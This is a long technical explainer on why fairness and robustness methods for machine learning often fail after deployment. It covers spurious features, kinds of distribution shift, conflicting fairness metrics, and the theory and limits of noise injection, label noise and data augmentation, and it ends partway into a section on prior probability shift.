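# Why fairness and robustness methods for machine learning often fail when deployed, and the limits of noise injection and data augmentation

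## Fairness, robustness and what changes between testing and use

Machine learning means fitting a computer program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The fitted program, or model, takes a description of a case (the pixels of a photo, the entries on a benefits form) and returns a prediction. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, or weights, until its predictions match the known answers, or labels, of the training examples as closely as possible. Researchers then score the model on a test set, which contains examples that weren't used in training but usually come from the same collection. A benchmark is a test set that many research groups share so that they can compare scores. Deployment is the use of the model on real cases after testing.

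Plain training, called empirical risk minimisation in the technical literature, minimises only the average error on the training data. A model with 95% accuracy may still be wrong half the time about a small group of people, or become much less accurate when the photos come from a different camera. Fairness methods try to make a model treat demographic groups more equally, and robustness methods try to keep it accurate when the data change. The two overlap. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) points out that some researchers treat fairness as a form of robustness and judge a model by its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group for which it does worst.

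Fairness and robustness methods often improve test scores, but the improvement is much less reliable in use. Amsterdam, for example, developed a model to select welfare applications for investigation. The city removed most of the measured bias against applicants with a migration background, but a live pilot then showed bias in the opposite direction, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Understanding how this can happen starts with what a model learns from its training data.

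### Core and spurious features

Most photos of cows show them on grass, so a model that detects grass will do well at detecting cows but will miss a cow on a beach. This is the standard example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) reproduces the output of one image-labelling system from a 2018 test by Beery, van Horn and Perona. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the system returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow at the seashore, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", all at 0.97 or above. For another beach photo, it returned "mammal" but not "cow".

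The shape of the animal is a core feature: its link to the answer holds across settings. The grass is a spurious feature, which predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) puts this formally. Split the input into a core part $x_c$ and a spurious part $x_s$, and write $y$ for the answer. Then

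$$P_{train}(x_c \mid y) = P_{test}(x_c \mid y), \qquad P_{train}(x_s \mid y) \neq P_{test}(x_s \mid y).$$

In words, cows look the same in both places and the scenery behind them does not. One consequence is that nobody can call a feature spurious without knowing where the model is going. For a model that will only ever see alpine farms, grass is a perfectly good clue. (The literature also speaks of shortcuts, confounders and "Clever Hans" behaviour, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gathers these names under one heading.)

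With standard training, a model learns to rely on a spurious feature because doing so lowers its error, and this may happen early. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for artificial data and a mathematically tractable kind of neural network, that the network learns the spurious feature faster than the core one at the start of training. The result applies when the spurious feature is common in the data and is a stronger signal than the core feature.

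Developers cannot reliably identify spurious features by checking how well each feature predicts the label, because a spurious feature can predict it about as well as a relevant one. *FiLoRA* (2026) measured mutual information, a statistic for how much one quantity reveals about another, on RAVDESS, a set of recordings of acted emotions. Surface details of the picture revealed about as much about the label as the actors' expressions did. An ordinary test set does not help much either, since it comes from the same collection and contains the same spurious features. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that when test data resemble the training data, relying on a spurious feature can improve the test score. A method that removes this reliance can therefore score slightly worse on the usual test, and its benefit appears only on data where the feature no longer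 predicts the label.

For that reason researchers split test sets into groups. A common choice is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, where the task is to tell blond from non-blond hair. Most of the blond people in it are women with long hair, so gender becomes a spurious feature, as *DDB* (2025) explains. Crossing hair colour with gender gives four groups, and a group label records which one a photo belongs to. Blond men are the difficult group because they don't fit the link between blond hair and women. Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, reports that plain training on CelebA gives 95.6% accuracy on average and 47.2% for the worst group. The paper is thin, so these figures serve only to illustrate how far average and worst-group accuracy can differ.

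### Three ways the data can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives after deployment. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives compact definitions of the main kinds, where $x$ is the input and $y$ is the answer. In each kind, one part of the joint distribution of $x$ and $y$ stays the same while another part changes.

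- The inputs change (covariate shift). $P(x)$ moves and $P(y \mid x)$ stays. A model trained on pasture photos starts to receive photos from the coast, and a cow is still a cow.
- The share of positive cases changes (prior probability shift, or label shift). $P(y)$ moves and $P(x \mid y)$ stays. In a pandemic more patients have the disease, while the sick show the same symptoms as before.
- The link between input and answer changes (concept shift). $P(y \mid x)$ moves and $P(x)$ stays. After 2020 a patchy haze on a chest X-ray that doctors used to label bacterial pneumonia might get the label COVID-19 instead.

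The two medical examples come from *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), which also notes that the best possible prediction can change in the pandemic case, because a patient with the same symptoms is now more likely to have the disease. A model that hasn't been retrained since before the pandemic will underestimate the risk, even though the disease causes the same symptoms as before.

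The kind of shift can depend on which parts of the input the model uses. For a model that uses the whole image, the move from pasture to coast is a change of inputs. For a model that uses only the grass, the link between the grass and the answer has broken, which is much worse. The table of shifts in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) also includes sub-population shift, in which each group stays the same and only the proportions of the groups change. This shift looks milder, but it can still make a model fail if its average performance depended on doing well on the largest group.

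Pfohl and colleagues use the same terms to describe differences between groups at a single moment. One group of patients may be older than another, have a higher rate of the disease, or have different outcomes from the same recorded symptoms. This matters for fairness because a model can face something like a distribution shift within its own test set.

### One model, several verdicts

Suppose a model screens 1,000 benefit applications from each of two groups, A and B, and flags some for investigation. Investigators then check every application, flagged or not. The confusion matrix for each group might look like this (the numbers are invented).

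| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Needed investigation, flagged (true positives, TP) | 80 | 240 |
| Needed investigation, not flagged (false negatives, FN) | 20 | 60 |
| No need, flagged (false positives, FP) | 90 | 70 |
| No need, not flagged (true negatives, TN) | 810 | 630 |

Five measures follow from it.

| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 17% | 31% |
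| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | 10% |
| False positive share | FP / everyone | 9% | 7% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 53% | 23% |

The model meets equalised odds exactly, because its true positive and false positive rates are the same for each group. It misses demographic parity, which requires it to flag each group at the same rate, by 14 percentage points. The vendor and the advocates for each group would all cite accurate but different figures. The vendor would cite equalised odds, an advocate for group B would cite the difference in flagging rates, and an advocate for group A would cite the false discovery rate, since more than half of the flags in group A are mistakes.

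The disagreement comes from the groups' different starting points. If $p$ is the share of a group that needs investigation, then

$$\text{selection rate} = p \times \text{true positive rate} + (1-p) \times \text{false positive rate}.$$

Here $p$ is 10% in group A and 30% in group B. If both groups have the same error rates, their selection rates can be equal only if the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. In that case, people who need investigating are no more likely to be flagged than people who don't.

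The impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, which here gives 17 / 31, or 0.55. It comes from hiring, where selection is the good outcome and the group with the low rate has the complaint. A fraud flag is a bad outcome, so the group flagged more often has the complaint. US agencies adopted guidelines with a threshold for the ratio in 1978. In the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 2024 text of those guidelines, a ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, and a smaller one may count if it is statistically and practically significant.

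That four-fifths rule has lost its official backing, though the ratio can still be calculated as before. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of 9 June, called the guidelines unconstitutional, partly because they push employers towards race-based decisions. *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, an article on the minor trade site TrustList, reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to drop the rule, but that employers can still be liable for disparate impact.

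A shift in the data can change some of these measures even when the model stays the same. For the invented model, suppose the share of group A that needs investigation doubles to 20%, while the applications that need investigation and those that don't each look the same as before. The true and false positive rates don't change. But the model now flags 160 applications correctly and 80 wrongly, so group A's selection rate rises to 24%, its false discovery rate falls to 33%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.55 to 0.77.

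### Four common repairs

Noise injection adds random disturbance to inputs, labels or weights during training. It is meant to stop a model from relying on fragile detail, such as high-frequency image patterns that are almost invisible to people. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* counts these patterns among the subtler shortcuts. If every pixel value shifts slightly from one pass to the next, a pattern that depends on exact values becomes less useful to the model.

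Data augmentation adds altered or synthetic copies of training examples, such as cropped photos, CVs with the names swapped, or cows pasted onto beaches. These supply cases missing from the training data. Because the correct answer stays the same while a feature varies, that feature no longer helps the model predict the answer. This works only for features that someone thought to vary.

An ensemble averages the predictions of several models or takes a vote among them. This reduces instability because models trained from different random starting points make partly different mistakes, some of which cancel out, but it doesn't correct mistakes that all the models make.

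Reweighting makes some training examples count more than others, usually to balance groups. In CelebA, for example, the few blond men could be given the same total weight as the many blond women. Balancing the classes is not always enough. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark of dog photos, has the same number of images for every breed, yet plain training on it still produced a model that mistook dachshunds for labradors, apparently because the test dachshunds stood in snow, as did most of the training labradors. To balance breed against background, a developer needs a group label recording the background of each photo.

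### Three things called bias

People use the word "bias" for reliance on a spurious feature, unequal errors between groups, and a wrong target or label. A model can have any one of these problems without the others, so mixing them up causes much of the confusion about whether a method works.

A model can rely on a spurious feature without wronging any demographic group, as when a cow detector relies on the grass in the background. Error rates can also differ between groups when the model uses no spurious feature. Pfohl and colleagues analyse optimal models, which return the true probability of the outcome given everything in the input, and show that these models generally still have different error rates in different groups when the groups' data differ. They conclude that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness where the data faithfully reflect an unequal world. The errors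 harm people whatever their cause, and that matters in deciding what to do about the gap, but forcing the error rates to be equal may mean giving some group worse predictions than the data allow.

A wrong label is the hardest of the three to detect. In group B, for example, the "correct" answers might have come from past caseworkers who were too quick to suspect its members. If 100 of the 300 applications labelled as needing investigation did not need it, and the model flags 80 of those, in line with its usual 80%, then there are really 150 false positives among 800 blameless applicants, a rate of 19%. The confusion matrix would still show 10%, the same as for group A. No statistic computed from that matrix can reveal the problem, because the labels used to build it are wrong. Pfohl and colleagues argue more generally that when bias enters through the framing of the problem, data collection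 or measurement, a model can predict the observed data accurately but systematically misjudge the real population, and the observed data cannot reveal this unless one already knows how the bias works.

Noise injection, data augmentation and ensembles mainly target unreliable features and unstable predictions. Reweighting can also target unequal errors, but none of the four methods corrects wrong labels.

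### What counts as failing in deployment

A method fails in deployment when it no longer improves on the alternative. If new conditions reduce accuracy from 90% to 70% with plain training, but only from 90% to 80% with a robustness method, the method has worked, even though accuracy fell.

Suppose a fairness method cuts the difference between two groups' false positive rates from ten percentage points to one on the test set. In use, the difference may return to nearly ten points. It may also reverse, so that the group that previously had fewer false positives now has more. Or the two groups may stay level while a gap opens for people the developers were not trying to balance, such as parents or older applicants. Without measuring these differences in use, developers cannot tell whether the method is working.

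Fairness is harder to measure after deployment than before. The investigators in the invented example checked every application, which a real office would rarely do. An office that investigates only flagged cases finds its true and false positives, but not the cases it should have investigated among the rest. It can calculate the selection rate, the false positive share and the false discovery rate, but not the true or false positive rate. It therefore cannot check equalised odds unless it also investigates a random sample of the applications that the model let through.

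Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. CNAF, the French social security agency, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

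## Theory: what noise and data augmentation change in a model

By the early 1990s, researchers had found that adding random noise to each training input on every pass sometimes helped neural networks do better on new data. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, explained this by showing that the noise acts like a penalty on steep responses, which are large changes in the output for small changes in the input. The derivation also shows which biases the noise does not affect.

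### Input noise as a penalty on steep responses

Write $f(x)$ for the model's output and $y$ for the correct answer. Plain training with squared error minimises the average of $(f(x)-y)^2$. Now add noise $\xi$ to the input, with mean zero, the same variance $\eta^2$ on every input feature, and no correlation between features. If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion gives

$$f(x+\xi) \approx f(x) + \sum_i \xi_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \xi_i \xi_j \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i \partial x_j}.$$

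Put this into the squared error and average over the noise. Terms with a single $\xi_i$ vanish because the noise has mean zero. Terms with two different features vanish because their noise is uncorrelated. Each $\xi_i^2$ averages to $\eta^2$, which leaves

$$E[(f(x+\xi)-y)^2] \approx E[(f(x)-y)^2] + \eta^2 E\Big[\sum_i \Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2\Big] + \eta^2 E\Big[(f(x)-y)\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}\Big].$$

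The first term on the right is the ordinary error, and the second is the penalty on steepness. The third is a problem because it can be negative, and Bishop's main step was to show that it can be ignored. Without added noise, the best possible $f(x)$ is the average of $y$ over all cases with input $x$, so the errors $f(x)-y$ average to zero at every $x$, even if individual errors are large. Small noise moves the best $f$ by an amount of order $\eta^2$. The third term is then of order $\eta^4$, which is negligible next to the second.

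The result holds only when the noise is small, there is plenty of data, and the network is flexible enough to represent that average. A similar argument works for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, but the penalty then also depends on the predicted probability.

The model approaches the average *recorded* answer, which matters for fairness. Random mistakes in the records cancel out, but systematic ones, like those of the over-suspicious caseworkers, stay in the average, and a penalty on steepness does not remove them.

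*Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) applies the same expansion to impulse noise, which wipes out scattered pixels. The resulting penalty grows with contrast, so training reduces the model's sensitivity to extreme pixel values the most and favours large-scale features over fine detail. This is much more useful when the spurious feature is a faint texture than when it is a green field that fills half the photo.

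### The same noise on a core and a spurious feature

In a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, the slopes are just the weights and the second derivatives are zero. The expansion then holds exactly, for noise of any size:

$$E[(f(x+\xi)-y)^2] = E[(f(x)-y)^2] + \eta^2 \sum_i w_i^2.$$

Statisticians call this ridge regression. It fits the data while charging for the square of each weight. Equivalently, the noise adds $\eta^2$ to the variance of every input feature and leaves the covariances between them alone, as *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) restates it. The best weights are therefore

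$$w = (\Sigma + \eta^2 I)^{-1} b,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features, $I$ is the identity matrix and $b$ lists each feature's covariance with $y$.

A small example shows what this does to a spurious feature. Let $y$ have mean zero and variance 1. The core feature is $y$ plus an independent error of variance 1, and the spurious feature is $y$ plus an independent error of variance 0.25. Then

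$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Plain training puts a weight of 0.167 on the core feature and 0.667 on the spurious one, because the spurious feature predicts $y$ more precisely in the training data. If the spurious feature becomes $-y$ plus its error in deployment, the model predicts $0.167 - 0.667 = -0.5$ on average for a case with $y = 1$. The table compares two ways of adding noise.

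| Training | Core weight | Spurious weight | Average prediction for $y=1$, as in training | Average prediction for $y=1$, sign flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.83 | −0.50 |
| Noise of variance 1 on both features | 0.217 | 0.348 | 0.57 | −0.13 |
| Noise of variance 1 on the spurious feature only | 0.357 | 0.286 | 0.64 | 0.07 |

Equal noise reduces the model's error after the flip, but the prediction still has the wrong sign. More noise shrinks the prediction towards zero without correcting its sign. With noise of variance $\eta^2$ on both features, the weights are in the ratio $0.25 + \eta^2$ to $1 + \eta^2$, so the spurious weight is always larger.

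Whether noise is equal across features also depends on their units. If the spurious feature were measured in units that made its values ten times larger, noise of variance 1 would hardly affect it, and nearly all the damage would be to the core feature. In the original units, the weights would become 0.094 and 0.719, which is worse than with no noise. The green field is a spurious feature of this kind because it is far larger than the disturbance.

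Adding noise to the spurious feature alone corrects the sign, but barely. After the flip, the mean squared error is 1.01, about the same as predicting zero for everyone. Stronger noise would do better. The main difficulty is that the developer has to know which feature is spurious. On an ordinary test set, the targeted noise raises the mean squared error from 0.17 to 0.28, so a developer who trusted that score would leave the noise out.

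### How equal noise opens a gap between groups

Noise can affect groups differently even when it is equally strong for everyone. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2019) proves that this can happen in linear regression even with unlimited data, correct labels, and the same true relationship between features and labels in both groups.

Suppose the true relationship is simply $y = x$. Two groups of equal size have average $x$ of +1 and −1, and the variance within each group is 1. The variance over everyone is 2, half of it within the groups and half between them. Training noise of variance 2 then reduces the slope from 1 to

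$$\frac{2}{2+2} = 0.5.$$

The fitted line still passes through the overall average, which is zero. So the model predicts 0.5 on average for the group whose true average is 1, and −0.5 for the group whose true average is −1. It under-predicts the first group and over-predicts the second, each by 0.5. Switching the noise off after training does not change these averages, because the slope is already too shallow.

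In general, if noise removes a fraction $\lambda$ of the slope, the groups' average errors differ by $\lambda$ times the true slope times the difference between the groups' means. Here that is $0.5 \times 1 \times 2 = 1$. Reducing the noise variance from 2 to 0.1 would shrink the difference to about 0.1.

The line also lies closer to the larger group, because it passes through the average of the whole population. If the group with the higher mean made up 20% of the population, the model would under-predict it by 0.88 on average and over-predict the majority by 0.22. When the groups are the same size, they have the same mean squared error, so a developer who compared only squared errors would conclude that the model treated them alike.

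Giving the model group membership as an extra input lets it fit a separate starting level for each group, which brings both average errors to zero. But in the example the slope drops further, to one third, and two people with the same true $x$ in different groups get predictions that differ by 1.33 on average. Khani and Liang describe this as a trade between unfairness to groups and unfairness to similar individuals. The unfairness to individuals also lasts longer. If the groups later come to have the same mean, a model without group membership immediately stops favouring either group, while a model that uses it keeps treating them differently until enough new training data arrive.

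Khani and Liang also added noise to every feature except group membership in three real datasets: crime rates in 1,994 US communities, final grade averages of 20,798 law students, and final grades of 649 secondary school students. When the model had no access to group membership, the difference in average error between groups grew in every comparison except the one between male and female law students, whose averages were already similar. None of these datasets satisfies the theorem's assumptions, so the results are good evidence that the effect does not require those assumptions to hold exactly.

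### Random errors in the labels

Noise can also be added to the labels. Seo, Lee and Han (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation*, proposed this as a way to weaken spurious links without knowing what they are. In each training batch, their method switches each label to a wrong class with a fixed probability. They reason that spurious links are more fragile than causal ones, so random errors should damage the spurious links more.

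In linear regression with unlimited data, label noise cannot reduce a model's relative reliance on a spurious feature. Khani and Liang note that random error in $y$ leaves the weights unchanged. Flipping yes/no labels, coded as +1 and −1, with probability $\rho$ multiplies every feature's covariance with the label by $1 - 2\rho$, so all the weights shrink by the same factor and the spurious feature's weight stays as large relative to the others. Any benefit must come from how a neural network learns from limited data.

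Seo and colleagues support their claim with a measurement on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photos in which gender predicts hair colour. They divided the information gender carries about the noisy hair-colour label by the information the true label carries about it. This ratio was 0.187 without noise and fell as they added noise. On other data, noise can raise the ratio. With two equally common classes and a spurious feature that matches the label 90% of the time, flipping 20% of the labels raises it from 0.53 to 0.62.

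Their experiments are more encouraging. With 20% label noise, worst-group accuracy on the hair task rose from 53.2% to 66.9%, while average accuracy fell from 95.1% to 93.8%. With 40% noise, worst-group accuracy was only 60.6%. On the task of telling whether a person is smiling, worst-group accuracy was already high, and the noise barely changed it (88.6% to 88.7%). On Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures pasted onto land or water backgrounds, worst-group accuracy rose from 52.3% to 58.2%. But when they added label noise to Group DRO, a method that uses group labels to concentrate on the group with the highest loss, the result on Waterbirds fell slightly, from 72.4% to 70.6%.

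Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, found instead that label noise increases reliance on spurious features. They corrupt the labels once, before training, and use a model with enough weights to memorise every example that doesn't fit the rule it learns. The outcome depends on how much each rule leaves the model to memorise.

Take 1,000 examples in which the core feature always gives the true label and the spurious feature gives it 90% of the time. With clean labels, a model that uses the core feature has nothing to memorise, and one that uses the spurious feature has 100 exceptions. Now flip 25% of the labels. The core rule disagrees with 250 recorded labels and the spurious rule with 300. The advantage of the core feature has fallen from 100 examples to 50. In general, it is

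$$n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta),$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $\gamma$ is the share in which the spurious feature matches the true label, and $\eta$ here stands for the share of flipped labels. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, and memorising an example costs weight. Qiao and Low prove for linear classifiers that once this advantage is too small to make up for the core feature being harder to use, the solution that relies on the spurious feature has the smaller weights. More data helps, since the advantage grows with $n$.

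When 10% of the labels in the real datasets were also corrupted, worst-group accuracy under plain training balanced across the groups fell from 86.7% to 61.4% on Waterbirds and from 88.1% to 63.1% on CelebA.

The most plausible explanation for the two papers' conflicting results is that Seo and colleagues redraw the noise in every batch. The same photo may be labelled blond on one pass and not blond on the next, so there is no fixed wrong label to memorise. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) supports the idea that memorisation causes the harm. It proves, for a small image-processing network and artificial data, that training on fixed wrong labels has two stages. The network first learns the real signal and in effect ignores the wrong labels. Later it memorises many of them and its accuracy on new data drops, so stopping at the end of the first stage avoids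 the damage. However, the experiments also differ in other ways. Qiao and Low's plain training had group information and started from a much higher worst-group accuracy, so there was more accuracy to lose.

Wrong labels also interfere with other repairs. Several popular methods give more weight to training examples with a high loss, on the theory that these come from neglected groups. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* that mislabelled examples also have a high loss, so these methods end up giving those examples more weight too. The problem gets worse when the errors fall mostly within minority groups. In that case, even a method designed to cope with label noise lost much of its benefit. Errors in real records may well be spread unevenly, unlike the noise a developer injects.

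### Augmentation as indifference to a chosen change

Data augmentation also acts as a penalty, this time on responses to a change that the developer chooses. Suppose $T_1(x), \dots, T_m(x)$ are altered copies of one training example, all with the label $y$, and $\bar f$ is the model's average prediction over them. The squared error on the copies splits exactly into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_j \big(f(T_j(x)) - y\big)^2 = (\bar f - y)^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \big(f(T_j(x)) - \bar f\big)^2.$$

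The first part is the error of the average prediction. The second penalizes the model for any response to the change. In the special case of small input noise, each copy is a slightly disturbed version of the original, and the second part is roughly Bishop's penalty on steepness. Unlike random noise, augmentation can also make large, specific changes, such as replacing a pasture with a beach by cutting and pasting.

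In the worked example, augmentation could replace the spurious feature in every training case with a random value from another case. The feature then carries no information about $y$, and the weights become 0.5 on the core feature and zero on the spurious one. The mean squared error is 0.5 whether or not the sign flips, while plain training has an error of 0.17 before the flip and 2.39 after it. But if the developer keeps each original alongside one altered copy, as people often do, the model still uses the spurious feature, with weights of 0.444 on the core feature and 0.222 on the spurious one.

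Deciding what to randomise is harder than the cow and pasture example suggests, because part of a background can be informative. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, use the example of fixed wildlife cameras. The number of trees behind an animal is an accident of the camera's position. But knowing whether the camera is in a Kenyan savanna or a Guatemalan forest helps identify the animal at any camera location, since wild African elephants don't live in Guatemala and the animal itself is often blurred or half hidden.

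Gao and colleagues analyse three kinds of augmentation in a linear model. Generic augmentation, such as flipping the image, leaves the accidental details of each camera in place. Randomising the whole background removes both those details and the habitat. Both approaches do badly at new cameras. Targeted augmentation randomises only those accidental details, for example by pasting an animal onto backgrounds from cameras that have also photographed its species. They prove that this reduces the expected error at new locations.

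The same model shows why collecting more photos may not help. With only a few cameras, some accidental detail will correlate with the habitat by chance, and ten times as many photos from the same cameras will reproduce that correlation. Removing it requires either new cameras or an augmentation designed by someone who already knows that the detail is accidental.

### Which features a network learns first

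The penalties above describe the best solution to the training problem, but a neural network reaches its solution in steps, and features it learns early can stop it from learning others. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a task in which the core signal is whether two inputs agree or differ, and a spurious shortcut is also available. During training, the spurious feature competes with the core feature and eventually suppresses it. This always happens when the spurious correlation is as strong as possible.

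*Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) argues that augmentation works largely by changing how easily a model learns some features relative to others. It can make a useful feature easier to learn, or a misleading one harder, without making the model's predictions invariant to any change in the input.

The theorem concerns images made of patches. One patch in each image contains a useful feature, which comes in several versions. For example, a cow might face left or right. A second patch contains a strong random pattern that is unique to the image and unrelated to the label. The network can classify a training image correctly either by learning the version of the useful feature in that image or by memorising the random pattern.

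Every image with a left-facing cow pushes the network's weights in the same direction, so the time it takes to learn that version is proportional to $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the share of images that contain it. Only one image pushes towards memorising its own random pattern. That takes a time proportional to $n/\sigma^q$, where $n$ is the number of images, $\sigma$ is the strength of the pattern and $q$ is a constant of at least 3 that depends on the network. Leaving out constants, the network learns a version before it memorises the images only if

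$$\rho > \frac{\sigma^q}{n}.$$

Suppose there are 1,000 images and $\sigma^q = 100$, so the threshold is 10%. One version of the feature appears in 70% of the images, and six rare versions appear in 5% each. The network learns the common version and memorises the other 300 images. It classifies every training image correctly but does little better than chance on new images with a rare version, so its overall error on new images is about 15%.

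Suppose we now add altered copies of the images, turning each version into every other. Each of the seven versions then makes up 14% of the enlarged training set. With 7,000 images the threshold falls to 1.4%, so the network learns all seven versions before it starts to memorise. Shen and colleagues prove that without augmentation the network fits the training data but never learns the rare versions, and that with augmentation it learns every version and its error on new data is close to zero.

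The proof covers a two-layer network with an unusual activation function, trained on images that have far more dimensions than there are examples. It also covers training only up to a particular time, so it doesn't rule out that longer training would pick up the rare versions. It assumes an augmentation that balances the versions perfectly, and a developer would need to know what the versions are to write one. Most importantly for spurious features, the misleading pattern in the theorem is different in every image, whereas grass is the same clue in thousands of images. Shen and colleagues only sketch the case of a shared spurious feature. In the sketch, how fast the network learns the feature depends on how much more often it appears in one class than in the other, so an augmentation that evened out the two frequencies would remove the training signal that leads the network to learn it.

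They tested the shared case on cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photos. They generated a single row of random pixel values and added it to a fraction of the training photos, at a fixed height in the upper half for cats and a fixed height in the lower half for dogs, so its position revealed the class. The test photos had no such row, so a network that relied on it would do worse on them.

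The researchers trained one group of networks without augmentation. For a second group, they moved only the planted row, by up to two pixels up or down on each pass. A row that started well away from the middle of the picture stayed in the correct half after every move, so it indicated the class as reliably as before. Test accuracy still improved. The moves had spread one easily learned pattern over five positions, and the networks learned it less readily. A third group trained on random crops, which shift the whole picture. These networks sometimes did better still, probably because the crops also varied the position of useful features such as ears.

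This is good evidence that augmentation can help without making a feature uninformative. It also implies that the network can still use the feature. The test photos contained no planted row, so the experiment measured what happens when the clue is missing, but not the harder case where the clue is misleading, such as a photo of a dog with the cat's row.

Augmentation also does not guarantee that a model will be insensitive to the change the developer chose. Azulay and Weiss, cited by Shen and colleagues, found that networks trained on many shifted and rescaled images could still change their answer when an unfamiliar image moved by one pixel. The penalty applies only to copies of the training examples, so a hiring model whose output stays the same when names are swapped on its training CVs may still change its output when names are swapped on CVs of a different kind.

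### Why the training data cannot show which feature is spurious

Targeted noise and targeted augmentation both depend on knowing which feature to target. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that an algorithm can't, in general, work that out from the training data.

The analysis begins with two yes/no features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a yes/no label. The data come equally from two settings, with no record of which example came from which. Across all the data, $X_1$ matches the label 75% of the time and $X_2$ 85% of the time.

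| | $X_2$ matches the label | $X_2$ does not match |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ matches the label | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| $X_1$ does not match | 21.25% | 3.75% |

In one process that produces this table, $X_1$ is the core feature. It matches the label 75% of the time in both settings, while $X_2$ matches 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. In a different process, $X_2$ is the core feature, with a match of 85% in both settings, while $X_1$ matches 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Because both processes produce the same table, more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. It would only make the same four percentages more precise. Yet relying on $X_2$ is correct if the second process produced the data, while a model that does so will fail in a new setting if the first did. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that, for data pooled in this way, one can always construct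 another process that produces the same data with a different set of core features.

They then built both cases from handwritten digits coloured red or green. In the first dataset, the shape of the digit is the core feature and the colour is spurious. In the second, the roles are reversed. The combined frequencies are those in the table. In the test data, the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time, while a random guess would match it 50% of the time.

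| Method | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failures (emphasises examples that a first model gets wrong) | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL (guesses the settings from a first model's behaviour) | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, given the true settings | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL appears to succeed on the first dataset, which is close to a standard benchmark for such methods. On the second, it discards the feature it should have kept. EIIL assumes that any feature a model relies on after ordinary training is spurious, which happens to be true of the benchmark. A method can therefore do very well on a benchmark because its designers and the benchmark's designers made the same guess about which features are spurious.

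Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Decompose-and-Compose*, found that the guess isn't reliable for images either. On Waterbirds, a model trained in the standard way paid more attention to the bird than to the background. On a dataset that joins photos of objects to handwritten digits, it paid more attention to the digit, which was the spurious part. Their method cuts images into parts and recombines them, so they need to know which part is core. They try both answers and keep the one that does better on a separate validation set, so the choice depends on that set and not on the training images.

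Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features whose link to the label stays the same across settings, is the only method in the table that works in both cases. It succeeds because its input includes the setting each example belongs to. When the data are split by setting, only one of the two features matches the label equally often in both halves. Lin and colleagues show that less direct information, such as the time or place at which each example was collected, can also be enough under certain conditions.

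Such records help only if the spurious link varies between the recorded settings. If two hospitals share the habit that creates the link, it will look like a core feature in the data from both. The variation can also be too small to help. Qiao and Low split Waterbirds and CelebA into two artificial settings each, and the strength of the spurious link differed by less than two percentage points between the two settings. They suggest this is one reason invariant risk minimisation showed no consistent advantage over plain training on the photos, although it had clearly beaten plain training on coloured digits with noisy labels.

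## Theory: which fairness results survive a change in the population

Even if a model uses the right features, its fairness figures can change with the population, as they did for the invented benefits model when more of group A needed investigation. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, work out which ones do when the share of positive cases changes by different amounts in different groups. (A positive case is one whose true answer is yes, such as a patient who has the disease or an application that needs investigation.)

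### Error rates carry over, selection rates drift

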